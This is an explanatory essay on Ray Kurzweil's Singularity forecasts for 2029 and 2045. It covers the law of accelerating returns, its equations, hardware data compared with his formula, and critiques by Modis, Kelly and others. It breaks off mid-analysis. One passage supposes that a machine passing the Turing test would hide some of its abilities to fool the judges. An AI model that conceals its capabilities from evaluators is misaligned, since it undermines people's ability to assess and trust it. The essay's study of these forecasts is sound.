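# Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Thesis and Public Indifference to Predicted Technological Change

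## Who is Ray Kurzweil, and what does he mean by the Singularity?

Ray Kurzweil, born in New York in 1948, is an American inventor and author known largely for two predictions. Since 1999 he has said that computers will match human intelligence by 2029. Since 2005 he has also said that around 2045 people will merge with machine intelligence far greater than their own, an event he calls the Singularity. Many scientists disbelieved him, and people who take such forecasts seriously often complain that the wider public is indifferent to them. Judging that complaint requires knowing what Kurzweil has claimed, which his critics and admirers sometimes misunderstand.

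Kurzweil came to forecasting from engineering. In 1965, as a teenager, he went on American television and played a piano piece composed by a computer he had built. In 1974 he founded a company that developed the first software able to recognise printed text in any ordinary typeface, and two years later he unveiled a machine that read books aloud to blind people. The musician Stevie Wonder used the first production model, and a conversation with him led Kurzweil to build the K250, a 1984 synthesiser that could imitate a grand piano. He followed it with a commercial speech-recognition program in 1987. Google hired him in 2012 to work on machine learning and language, and by 2024 his title there was principal researcher and AI visionary.

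Kurzweil began forecasting technology to plan his own inventions. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, not because engineers cannot make them work. An inventor has to design for the components and market that will exist when the product is ready. So in the 1970s Kurzweil began to model how quickly processors, memory and communications were improving, and in the 1980s he used the models to project what would be possible in 2000, 2010 and beyond. The Singularity thesis grew out of this product-planning method, which he extended from a few years to several decades.

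Kurzweil developed his forecasts over several books. At the end of *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he predicted that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence some time before 2050. He later admitted that he had found it hard to look past that point. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he settled on 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extended the forecast to the merger of human and machine intelligence and dated the Singularity to 2045. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he described the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers that engineers could copy. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

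### The idea before Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians and a founder of computing. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Kurzweil prints this sentence as von Neumann's own words and takes it to describe exponential growth, but it is Ulam's summary of the conversation and mentions no rate of growth. Von Neumann's published worry was more practical. His 1955 Fortune essay, *Can we survive technology*, argued that industry had used up the geographical and political room that once made rapid progress safe.

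I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, supplied a mechanism. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He thought the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, and opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same again. The first one would therefore be the last invention that people ever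 need to make. Kurzweil's quotation of this passage leaves out the condition Good attached, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000.

The condition survives in a paper by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who gave the Singularity its modern sense. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a symposium sponsored by NASA that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it:

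- computers that become superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the person using one counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. Once superhuman minds exist, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". Science-fiction writers had already run into this problem, since even their most careful extrapolations could not reach more than a few decades ahead.

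### Three meanings of one word

By 1993, "singularity" could mean accelerating change, runaway growth in intelligence or a limit on prediction, and it has since gained more meanings. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature, including a crisis of excessive complexity and the midpoint of an S-shaped growth curve, and reported three main groupings. The first is accelerating change, the claim that technology, and the economy and society with it, grows exponentially or faster. The second is a prediction horizon, the claim that beyond some date, change will be so fast, or the minds directing it so superior, that nobody alive now can forecast what happens. The third is an intelligence explosion, Good's feedback loop in which smarter systems build still smarter ones until they far surpass people.

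Superintelligence could arrive without accelerating change. In one of the models that Sandberg reviews, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. People are poor at noticing differences between systems that are all much less intelligent than they are, so for a long time nothing seems to happen, and then the machines appear to leap past them. Technology could also speed up for a century under human direction without ever producing a superhuman mind.

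Writers still conflate these meanings. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues treat "the Singularity" of Vinge and Kurzweil as a later name for Good's intelligence explosion. Conflating the meanings leads to bad arguments, because a reader who finds a flaw in one claim may think all three are wrong. Sandberg complains of a related mistake. Many people assume from the name that the theory requires some quantity to become infinite, and they dismiss it as physically absurd, although hardly anyone in the debate believes in infinite progress.

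Sandberg classes Kurzweil's idea of the Singularity as one of accelerating change, and the definition in Kurzweil's 2005 book supports this. Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period when technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it leaves human life "irreversibly transformed".

In mathematics, a singularity is, in the simplest case, a point where a function has no finite value. For example, 1/x grows past every limit as x shrinks towards zero, and a quantity that followed the formula 1/(2045 − t), where t is the year, would do the same as 2045 approached. Mathematicians call such growth hyperbolic. Exponential growth, by contrast, remains finite at every date. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times its original size after ten years and about a million times after twenty. Kurzweil builds his case on exponential growth, some of it with a rate that itself rises,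 and says that the growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". The rupture he describes is how very fast growth looks to people who cannot keep up with it. In 2024 he called the term "singularity" a metaphor.

Kurzweil is less clear about how much anyone can predict beyond the Singularity. In 2005 he granted that people cannot make complete sense of what lies past it, but he found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look, and went on to describe a civilisation that turns the matter of the universe into computing machinery. His later book is more cautious. In it he justifies the metaphor by our present inability to comprehend so radical a shift, and concedes that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like afterwards. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a review in The New Republic, describes his Singularity as hard to pin down "by design". That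 is a fair complaint about his prose, but his position is more consistent than it sounds, because he expects human understanding to grow along with what it has to understand. The limit on prediction therefore moves back as people approach it, whereas Vinge's stays fixed.

Kurzweil also includes the intelligence explosion, as one stage of a much older process. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each using the information processing of the one before: physics and chemistry, life and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally the spread of that intelligence through the cosmos. Machines that redesign themselves appear in the fifth epoch. Kurzweil uses them to answer the objection that accelerating progress might stall once it outruns the speed of human thought. By then, he argues, much of the thinking will no longer be biological.

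Because of this difference in emphasis, different evidence bears on each argument. Good's argument depends on whether a sufficiently clever machine could improve its successors, so even a thousand years of slow progress beforehand would not weaken it. Kurzweil's argument relies on a historical trend. If technology has not been accelerating in the way he describes, or is about to stop accelerating, his dates lose their support even if Good was right.

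### Two dates and a merger

Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 is based on the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Human judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil expected computers to pass by the end of the 2020s, which he thought would show that their intelligence was indistinguishable from a human's. In a 2024 Science Friday interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he said that his 1999 forecast covered both the Turing test and artificial general intelligence (AGI), "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do".

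Passing the Turing test and reaching AGI are different achievements. AGI usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and holding a convincing conversation is only one such task. Kurzweil connects the two by arguing that a valid test would be very demanding. To fool the judges, a machine would have to master language and common sense, and also hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to every mathematics problem would give it away. He thinks that by the time it passed, it would outdo the best humans in most fields. If that argument fails, the Turing test and AGI are separate predictions with the same date.

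Superintelligence and transformative AI are distinct from AGI. Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond that of the ablest people, which is what Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge distinguished a weak form, a human-like mind that runs much faster, from a strong form that differs in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would arrive at any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Because this definition concerns effects rather than abilities, a system might meet it without being able to perform every human task, and a fully general system might take years to meet it.

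Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with machines by 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis by a group that studies AI forecasts, traces the date largely to an extrapolation of computing hardware. Kurzweil expects engineers in the 2030s to connect the upper layers of the neocortex to computers in the cloud, so that a person thinks partly with brain cells and partly with simulated ones. He predicts that the artificial part will soon be much larger than the biological part, and that by 2045 it will have multiplied human intelligence millions of times. In the radio interview, he compared the result to a phone that nobody has to type on, and said the thought would simply appear.

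Three technologies are meant to bring this about, and Kurzweil abbreviates them as GNR.

- Genetics, by which he means biotechnology generally, treats living things as information that people can rewrite. Its main use is to hold off disease and ageing. It has a ceiling, because a body that builds everything from proteins is limited in strength and speed.
- Nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, removes that ceiling. Robots small enough to travel through the capillaries of the brain would exchange signals with its neurons.
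- Robotics is his label for human-level AI and what follows from it, and it supplies the intelligence that the other two connect to human bodies.

The merger therefore requires more than software. Even if AI reached human level in 2029 as predicted, the Singularity could fail to arrive in 2045 if nanotechnology lagged or people declined to have machines in their heads. The merger also sets Kurzweil apart from writers who imagine machines replacing humanity. He writes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". Vinge had considered a similar idea, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought it was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, but he was unsure that it was any safer.

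### Four ways of not responding

Kurzweil has long thought that his message fails to sink in. In 2005 he wrote that people readily agree that the power of ideas to change the world is accelerating, but that few of them appreciate what follows from it. In 2024 he described two kinds of reaction to his 2005 book. Most readers found the subject remote from daily life, while many critics thought his timeline too optimistic or the Singularity impossible. A person who tells a pollster that they are not worried about the Singularity might be apathetic, but they might also never have heard of it, think it nonsense, or be looking forward to it.

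Ignorance is the simplest case, and it is not really an attitude, because someone who has never heard the claim cannot be indifferent to it. Researchers can detect ignorance in a survey only by asking people what they have heard before asking how they feel.

Disbelief in Kurzweil's forecast is a judgement, sometimes a well-informed one, and it may concern the date more than the event. Kurzweil told Science Friday about a Stanford conference where, as he remembers it, about a thousand people discussed his 1999 forecast that computers would reach human level within thirty years. He said everyone agreed it would happen, but nobody accepted his date, and the average estimate was a hundred years. The attendees cared enough about the question to travel to a conference on it, yet they expected the event about seventy years later than he did. For anyone deciding what to do this decade, that is nearly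 the same as thinking it will never happen.

Optimism can lead people to believe the Singularity is coming without worrying about it. So can accepting the prediction without connecting it to their own lives. Optimists can still see dangers. Kurzweil expects the Singularity to transform life "profoundly for the better" but warns that if people mishandle the risks, "our very survival is in question". Vinge accepted much the same forecast but wished he could watch from a thousand years away. People's estimates of how likely the event is are therefore a poor guide to how they feel about it.

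Concern without action is the hardest of the four to interpret, because it is often unclear what a worried person ought to do. Vinge offered little guidance. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against building superhuman machines would only ensure that someone else built them first. He allowed that people might still influence the starting conditions, as a small push can set off an avalanche, but added that it may not be clear which push is the right one.

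## How does the law of accelerating returns lead to 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil gets both dates by comparing the price of computation with the capacity of the human brain. This requires forecasting the price several decades ahead, and he trusts such a forecast because of the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001) set out the theory, along with his data, equations and a list of dates, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*.

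### Better tools and new paradigms

The law starts from a feedback loop. An evolutionary process uses the methods it developed at one stage to create the next, so each stage begins with better tools than the last and takes less time. Kurzweil counts both biology and technology as evolutionary processes. Primitive cells took billions of years to develop, the great changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and Homo sapiens took hundreds of thousands. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but by the year 1000 a fundamental change in technology took only a century or two. Kurzweil adds a second loop. When a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, which increases the growth rate.

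Kurzweil answers the objection that exponential growth always hits a limit by distinguishing individual technologies from technology as a whole. He accepts that each technology reaches a limit, as a rabbit population does when it runs out of food and space. A method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, which he calls a paradigm, improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as engineers exhaust its possibilities, following an S-shaped curve. When one paradigm levels off, he argues, a different one takes over, and the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. In his view, the whole process draws on its own accumulated order and on the variety of its surroundings, and neither runs out. Matter and energy do set a ceiling, but he does not expect civilisation to approach it this century.

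Kurzweil's main example is computing. The best-known trend is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, who noted in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. Kurzweil points out that computation was getting cheaper long before chips existed, and he counts five paradigms of computing.

| Paradigm | Example |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | Machines that processed the 1890 US census |
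| Relays | A British codebreaking machine of the Second World War |
| Vacuum tubes | The computer with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election |
| Separate transistors | Machines used in the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | The personal computer on which Kurzweil dictated the essay |

To measure the trend, Kurzweil plotted the calculations per second per 1,000 dollars of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He used a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. His points curved upwards because speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

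This is good evidence that the trend survived four changes of hardware, but weaker evidence that it will survive a fifth. A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each new paradigm is ready when the old one levels off and has a much higher ceiling. The theory guarantees neither condition. Kurzweil expected transistor shrinking to end by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to follow. That was a judgement about engineering, which he could not deduce from the law.

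### From the feedback loop to an equation

The mathematical model leaves out the S-curves and keeps only the feedback. It has two main quantities. V is the power of computers, measured as the calculations per second that a fixed sum buys. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computer power is proportional to knowledge:

V = C₁·W

He also assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computer power, because engineers with better computers learn faster:

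dW/dt = C₂·V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂·W. Because W grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially, so W = W₀·e^(C₁C₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. V is proportional to W, so both double at the same constant interval.

In the data on the 49 machines, however, the doubling time shrank. Kurzweil therefore brings in the money that the world spends on computation, N, and assumes that it grows exponentially at its own rate, c. New knowledge now depends on N multiplied by V. With the constants gathered into a single k, the equation becomes:

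dW/dt = k·e^(ct)·W

Dividing both sides by W shows what has changed. The growth rate of knowledge used to be a fixed number, and now it is k·e^(ct), which itself rises exponentially. Adding up that rate from the start to time t gives the solution:

W = W₀·exp((k/c)(e^(ct) − 1))

This is double exponential growth, with one exponential sitting in the exponent of another.

Kurzweil got this step wrong in 2001. He gave the solution as V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t) and called it a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression simplifies to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). Its exponent grows only as the square of time, so it grows faster than an exponential but, in the long run, far slower than a double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, gives a true double exponential that matches the correct solution above except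 for a constant factor. The error did not affect his dates, because he calculated those from a separate formula fitted to data on the machines.

The model's assumptions matter more than the slip. Kurzweil calls it conservative to make computer power merely proportional to knowledge, since independent innovations multiply one another's effects. He does not allow for each new idea being harder to find than the last. Economists handle this by letting growth depend on some power of the existing stock of knowledge, W, so that dW/dt = k·W^p, as the philosopher Toby Ord describes in a recent essay on AI systems that help to build their successors. If p is exactly 1, as in Kurzweil's basic model, growth is exponential. Economists call this case a knife-edge because any other value of p changes the form of growth. If p is one half, W grows only as the square of time, and if p is even slightly above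 1, W reaches infinity at a finite date.

Kurzweil also assumes that the world's spending on computation will keep growing. In his equations, all of the acceleration comes from c, the growth rate of that spending. If spending levelled off, the doubling time would stop shrinking and growth would be ordinary exponential growth.

### What the formula gives for 2026

The formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines is:

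calculations per second per 1,000 dollars = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11, or −5, so 1,000 dollars bought roughly one calculation a day. In 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11, or 9.4, so the same amount bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The formula and its slope have the following values in other years.

| Year | Calculations per second per 1,000 dollars | Doubling time |
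|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 10.5 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

In late 2023, the formula reaches 2 × 10¹⁶, Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the human brain's capacity. His list of dates also gives 2023, although elsewhere in the same essay he says personal computers will reach that capacity around 2020.

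Hardware has fallen well behind this curve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, calculated the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023. By the end of 2025, the average dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, counting each calculation on 16-bit numbers as sixteen bit-operations. At that rate, 1,000 dollars bought about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit calculations per second. The formula predicts more than a thousand times as much for 2025, and its prediction for 2016 was already above the level actually reached in 2025.

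Different ways of counting do not close the gap. AI chips can also work with less precise 4-bit numbers, which would quadruple the figure and leave the hardware about 300 times short. Inflation since 2001 accounts for less than a factor of two. Epoch AI's figures overstate the hardware's performance per dollar, because they use each chip's theoretical peak speed and count only the price of the chip, not the server around it. AI chips are a fair comparison because Kurzweil's figures for the years after 2000 assume the simple calculations that neural networks need, and AI chips specialise in them.

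The growth rate is lower too. Epoch AI puts the improvement at 49 per cent a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, whereas Kurzweil's formula implies a doubling in less than eleven months. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, and gave a doubling time of about sixteen months. His formula implies an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. He wrote in 2024 that the world had "kept on schedule for the Singularity", but by his own figures growth had continued at an exponential rather than a double exponential rate.

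### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil also claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he adds that the first hundred of those years of progress will take only twenty-five calendar years.

If the rate of progress is one year of progress per year in 2000 and doubles every ten years, then t years later it is 2^(t/10). The total over T years is (10/ln 2)·(2^(T/10) − 1), where ln 2 is about 0.693. This gives about 67 years of progress in the first twenty-five years, 100 in the first thirty, and 14,800 over the whole century.

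Counting each decade at the rate it reaches only at its end reproduces Kurzweil's own figures. Twenty-five years then contain 10×2 + 10×4 + 5×8 = 100 years of progress, and the century contains 10×(2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. The same method produces the twenty years of progress he allows for the twentieth century, where the continuous sum gives fourteen. It inflates his totals by between a third and a half, but does not change the ratio between the centuries, since ten doublings multiply any amount by 1,024. In 2001 he added that the acceleration was itself speeding up, which would raise the true total, but he gave no figure for it.

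A deeper problem is that Kurzweil never defines a year of progress. In *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, the computer scientist Edward Felten took progress to mean something like the advance of knowledge, understanding or well-being. He calculated that 20,000 years of progress implies growth of about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, progress doubles every decade, so each decade adds as much as all earlier time put together. Humanity would then have progressed as much between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992. Felten thought this was false on any reasonable definition of progress.

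The claim is true for some quantities, such as the computing power a dollar buys, which has grown faster than the claimed rate for decades. It is very hard to believe for knowledge or well-being, and nobody can test it without a unit for measuring them. Kurzweil would say that he is counting paradigm shifts, but then he needs a rule for how large a change has to be to count as one, and different rules give different rates. The claim is best read as rhetoric. The dates 2029 and 2045 depend instead on the price of computation, which people can measure.

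### How calculations become intelligence

Kurzweil needs an estimate of the brain's computing power to turn his projections for computers into dates for machine intelligence. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he used 10¹⁶ as an estimate of what it would take to reproduce the function of every brain region without copying every cell. Simulating the complicated behaviour of each neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹. By 2024 he had lowered his working figure to 10¹⁴.

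Under exponential growth, even estimates of the brain's computing speed that differ by a factor of 100,000 shift the forecast relatively little. On Kurzweil's formula, raising the estimate from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second delays the date at which 1,000 dollars buys a brain's worth of computation only from 2023 to 2031. At Epoch AI's slower growth rate, the same factor of 1,000 adds about seventeen years, so the choice of estimate matters more now than it did in 2001. If a brain performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second, 1,000 dollars' worth of AI chips had nearly matched it by the end of 2025, but if it performs 10¹⁶, the match is more than a decade away.

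Kurzweil has always said that matching the brain's computing power is not enough without the right software. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, reproduced in the forum post *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, he expected the hardware by 2020 and the software by around 2030, so 2029 is mainly a forecast about software.

In 2005 Kurzweil expected neuroscience to supply methods that AI still lacked. In a Q&A about *The Singularity Is Near*, he said that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year and that researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen regions of the brain. He thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He predicted that engineers would combine the brain's methods, above all its skill at recognising patterns, with existing AI techniques and reach human-level AI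 by the end of the 2020s.

AI Impacts found a gap in this argument. Kurzweil shows that scanning tools and databases are growing exponentially, and he says that models follow closely behind the data. But he never uses this growth to estimate how many years of work remain, so the reader cannot tell whether the software will be ready at the same time as the hardware. Understanding of the brain also may not grow in proportion to the data about it.

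Researchers then advanced AI without needing to reverse-engineer the brain. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil credits the breakthroughs of the past decade to artificial neural networks with many layers, which learn from examples and whose basic design is partly inspired by the brain. Researchers had neglected this approach for decades because they lacked the computing power and data to make it work. By his calculation, the price-performance of computation rose about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and the method became practical.

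If training on cheap hardware can produce the software, falling prices drive both the hardware and software forecasts, and Kurzweil no longer needs neuroscientists to explain the brain on schedule. But this change also weakens his argument, because a trained network need not use as many calculations as a brain. His estimate of the brain's calculations had specified what a copy would need, and it is now only a rough guide to when human-level AI might appear.

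The date for the Singularity comes from applying the same method to the whole human race. AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation from the 2005 book:

- Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each make 10²⁶.
- By the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
- The world was already spending more than 100 billion dollars a year on computation, and Kurzweil expects a trillion a year by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of 1,000 dollars.
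- In the mid-2040s, therefore, each year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil expects the computing capacity produced each year to match that of the human race in the early 2030s, but he thinks this expansion of intelligence is too small to call the Singularity. He chose 2045 because the billionfold increase he expects by then seemed profound enough.

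AI Impacts objected that Kurzweil gives no reason for the threshold. A billionfold increase might mark the latest point by which something drastic should have happened, but it is unclear why the events of the 2030s would not already be drastic. Kurzweil's formula also does not quite produce 2045. It gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations per second for that year, about one-fortieth of the required 10²⁶. It reaches 10²⁶ only around 2049, the date he also prints in the 2005 appendix. A threshold a thousand times lower would move the date about seven years earlier. On his own curve, 2045 is a reasonable round figure for the middle of the century.

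It looks much less reasonable at the growth rate that Epoch AI measured. If chips improved by 49 per cent a year from their late 2025 level, 1,000 dollars would not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until the 2090s. Spending, by contrast, has kept up with Kurzweil's assumption. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about 60 billion dollars on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks. A year's purchases at that pace would supply about 2 × 10²² calculations per second, which equals two million brains on his 2005 estimate or 200 million on his latest one. Kurzweil expects ten billion brains' worth a year by the early 2030s.

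### Does the curve have a special point?

Kurzweil often writes as if the mathematics implied a break. In 2005 he said that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and that growth would look almost vertical before the middle of the century. But an exponential curve has no knee. If dx/dt = x and x starts at 1, the solution is e^t, and moving along the curve by any time s multiplies every value by the constant e^s. Each stretch of the curve is therefore a scaled copy of every other stretch of the same length, and where the bend appears depends on the scale of the graph.

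Hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, becomes infinite in a finite time. If dx/dt = x² and x starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), and that time is t = 1. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single unit, and the equation fixes the date at which they end. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that a power of x only slightly above 1 is enough to produce a singularity. If the power is (n + 1)/n, the singularity arrives at t = n. A larger n postpones it, but it disappears only when the power falls to 1.

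Double exponential growth lies between them. Moravec obtained it from a growth rate of x(1 + log x), which is only a little faster than a rate of x. The three cases compare as follows, each starting from x = 1.

| Equation | Solution | Time to double | Reaches infinity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = x | e^t | Always the same | Never |
| dx/dt = x(1 + log x) | exp(e^t − 1) | Keeps shrinking | Never |
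| dx/dt = x² | 1/(1 − t) | Halves with every doubling | At t = 1 |

Kurzweil considered the hyperbolic case in the 2005 appendix and rejected it. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and he thought the data fitted a double exponential. He suggested that the extra logarithm could come from a network effect, since each user gains something as a network grows, but the gains get smaller as it gets larger.

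In 2006 the writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post on his blog The Technium, that exponential growth doesn't give the Singularity a date. He pointed out that anyone who plots exponential growth up to the present will see it shoot upwards at the end. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the Singularity was happening then. Kelly's main example was one of Kurzweil's charts, which shows the gaps between major events in biological and technological history shrinking towards the present. Kurzweil had stopped the line about thirty years short of the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, it implied that the Singularity was already happening. Kelly concluded that the Singularity is "always near". He republished the post twenty years later with a note saying that he still thinks the Singularity is an illusion.

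Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the Singularity is not a discrete event. He correctly rejected Drum's extension of the chart, because both its axes are logarithmic. The chart measures time backwards from the present, and on a logarithmic scale that distance can shrink forever without reaching zero. A straight line on such a chart makes events pile up at whatever moment its author chose as the present, so nobody can use it to forecast. Kurzweil said he had meant it only to show that acceleration had occurred.

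Kurzweil's main reply was that the same proportional growth can have very different consequences depending on the starting size. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, which looks identical on a logarithmic graph but changed the world.

This answers Kelly, because a smooth curve can cross a level that matters, as rising water does when it reaches the top of a dam. But the curve does not determine which levels matter, so Kurzweil has to choose them on other grounds. He uses the capacity of one brain and a billion times the capacity of all brains, and his dates can be no more reliable than those two numbers. Double exponential growth does not give the curve a built-in break either. Its doubling time shrinks and could in principle become too short for people to follow,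 but on Kurzweil's formula this happens very slowly. The price-performance of computers would still take eight months to double in 2045, and the doubling time would not fall to one month until about 2218.

A sharper break would have to come from machines that take over the work of designing their successors. Ord illustrates this with a thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory. Suppose AI researchers run on computers, and their work doubles the speed of those computers in two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and after four years their speed is infinite.

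Ord argues that the singularity in this account results almost entirely from the shrinking intervals. Real feedback comes in rounds, because people or machines must design, build and test each new system before it can help develop the next. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If it stays above some fixed positive minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into a given period, and no quantity can reach infinity, however much each round improves it. Even dx/dt = x², the textbook equation for a singularity, produces only double exponential growth when it proceeds in equal steps. A true singularity requires the rounds to shorten towards zero so quickly that their total length is finite.

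Rounds of improvement in chips can be long. Epoch AI found that price-performance barely improved from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within a year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over the market. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero, so in practice even a runaway process would probably stay finite, as Kurzweil has said since 2001.

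## Does technological progress really accelerate in this way?

Kurzweil's equations show what would happen if technological progress sped up further progress in the way he assumes, but they cannot show that it does. His law combines three claims that need different evidence. The narrowest is that computing gets exponentially cheaper. A century of price data supports this, though prices have recently fallen more slowly than his formula implies. Another is that AI speeds up AI research, which nobody could test until capable systems existed. The broadest is that technology as a whole accelerates, and most objections concern this claim.

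### Counting milestones

The main evidence for general acceleration is the charts of major events in Kurzweil's 2005 book, one of which Kelly attacked. Some of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster who became one of the book's harshest reviewers. Modis had collected timelines of the most important events since the Big Bang. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explained how weak some of them were. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's covered the whole period with dates. A Nobel laureate had sent a list without dates, so Modis supplied them himself. One list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and another was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil added the average that Modis had calculated from the other lists, and then presented what he called fifteen independent sources, while Modis counts twelve.

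Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, sorted 302 events into 28 clusters, or milestones. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, so a shorter gap between milestones meant faster change. He fitted two curves to the result, and they matched the past about equally well. On the exponential curve, the next milestones fell in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and by 2022 they were arriving every six days. On the other curve, which rises and then falls, the next two fell in 2033 and 2078.

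In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* twenty years after his first forecast, Modis reported that none of the milestones due by 2018 on the exponential curve had appeared. He thought the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The missing milestones count against the exponential curve, but only mildly, because Modis decides what qualifies as a milestone. Someone who considered the smartphone or the deep-learning breakthroughs of the 2010s as important as the transistor would score the forecasts differently.

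Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, re-analysed Modis's list and concluded that Kurzweil had misdescribed its shape. For each milestone, Korotayev divided one by the number of years until the next, which gives a rate, and fitted this formula:

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − year)

This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity in 2029. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years in the first century AD and one per century around 1829. It accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the rates. Korotayev then repeated the analysis with a list of twenty "biospheric revolutions" that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled from entirely different sources. The curve was almost the same, with its singularity in 2027.

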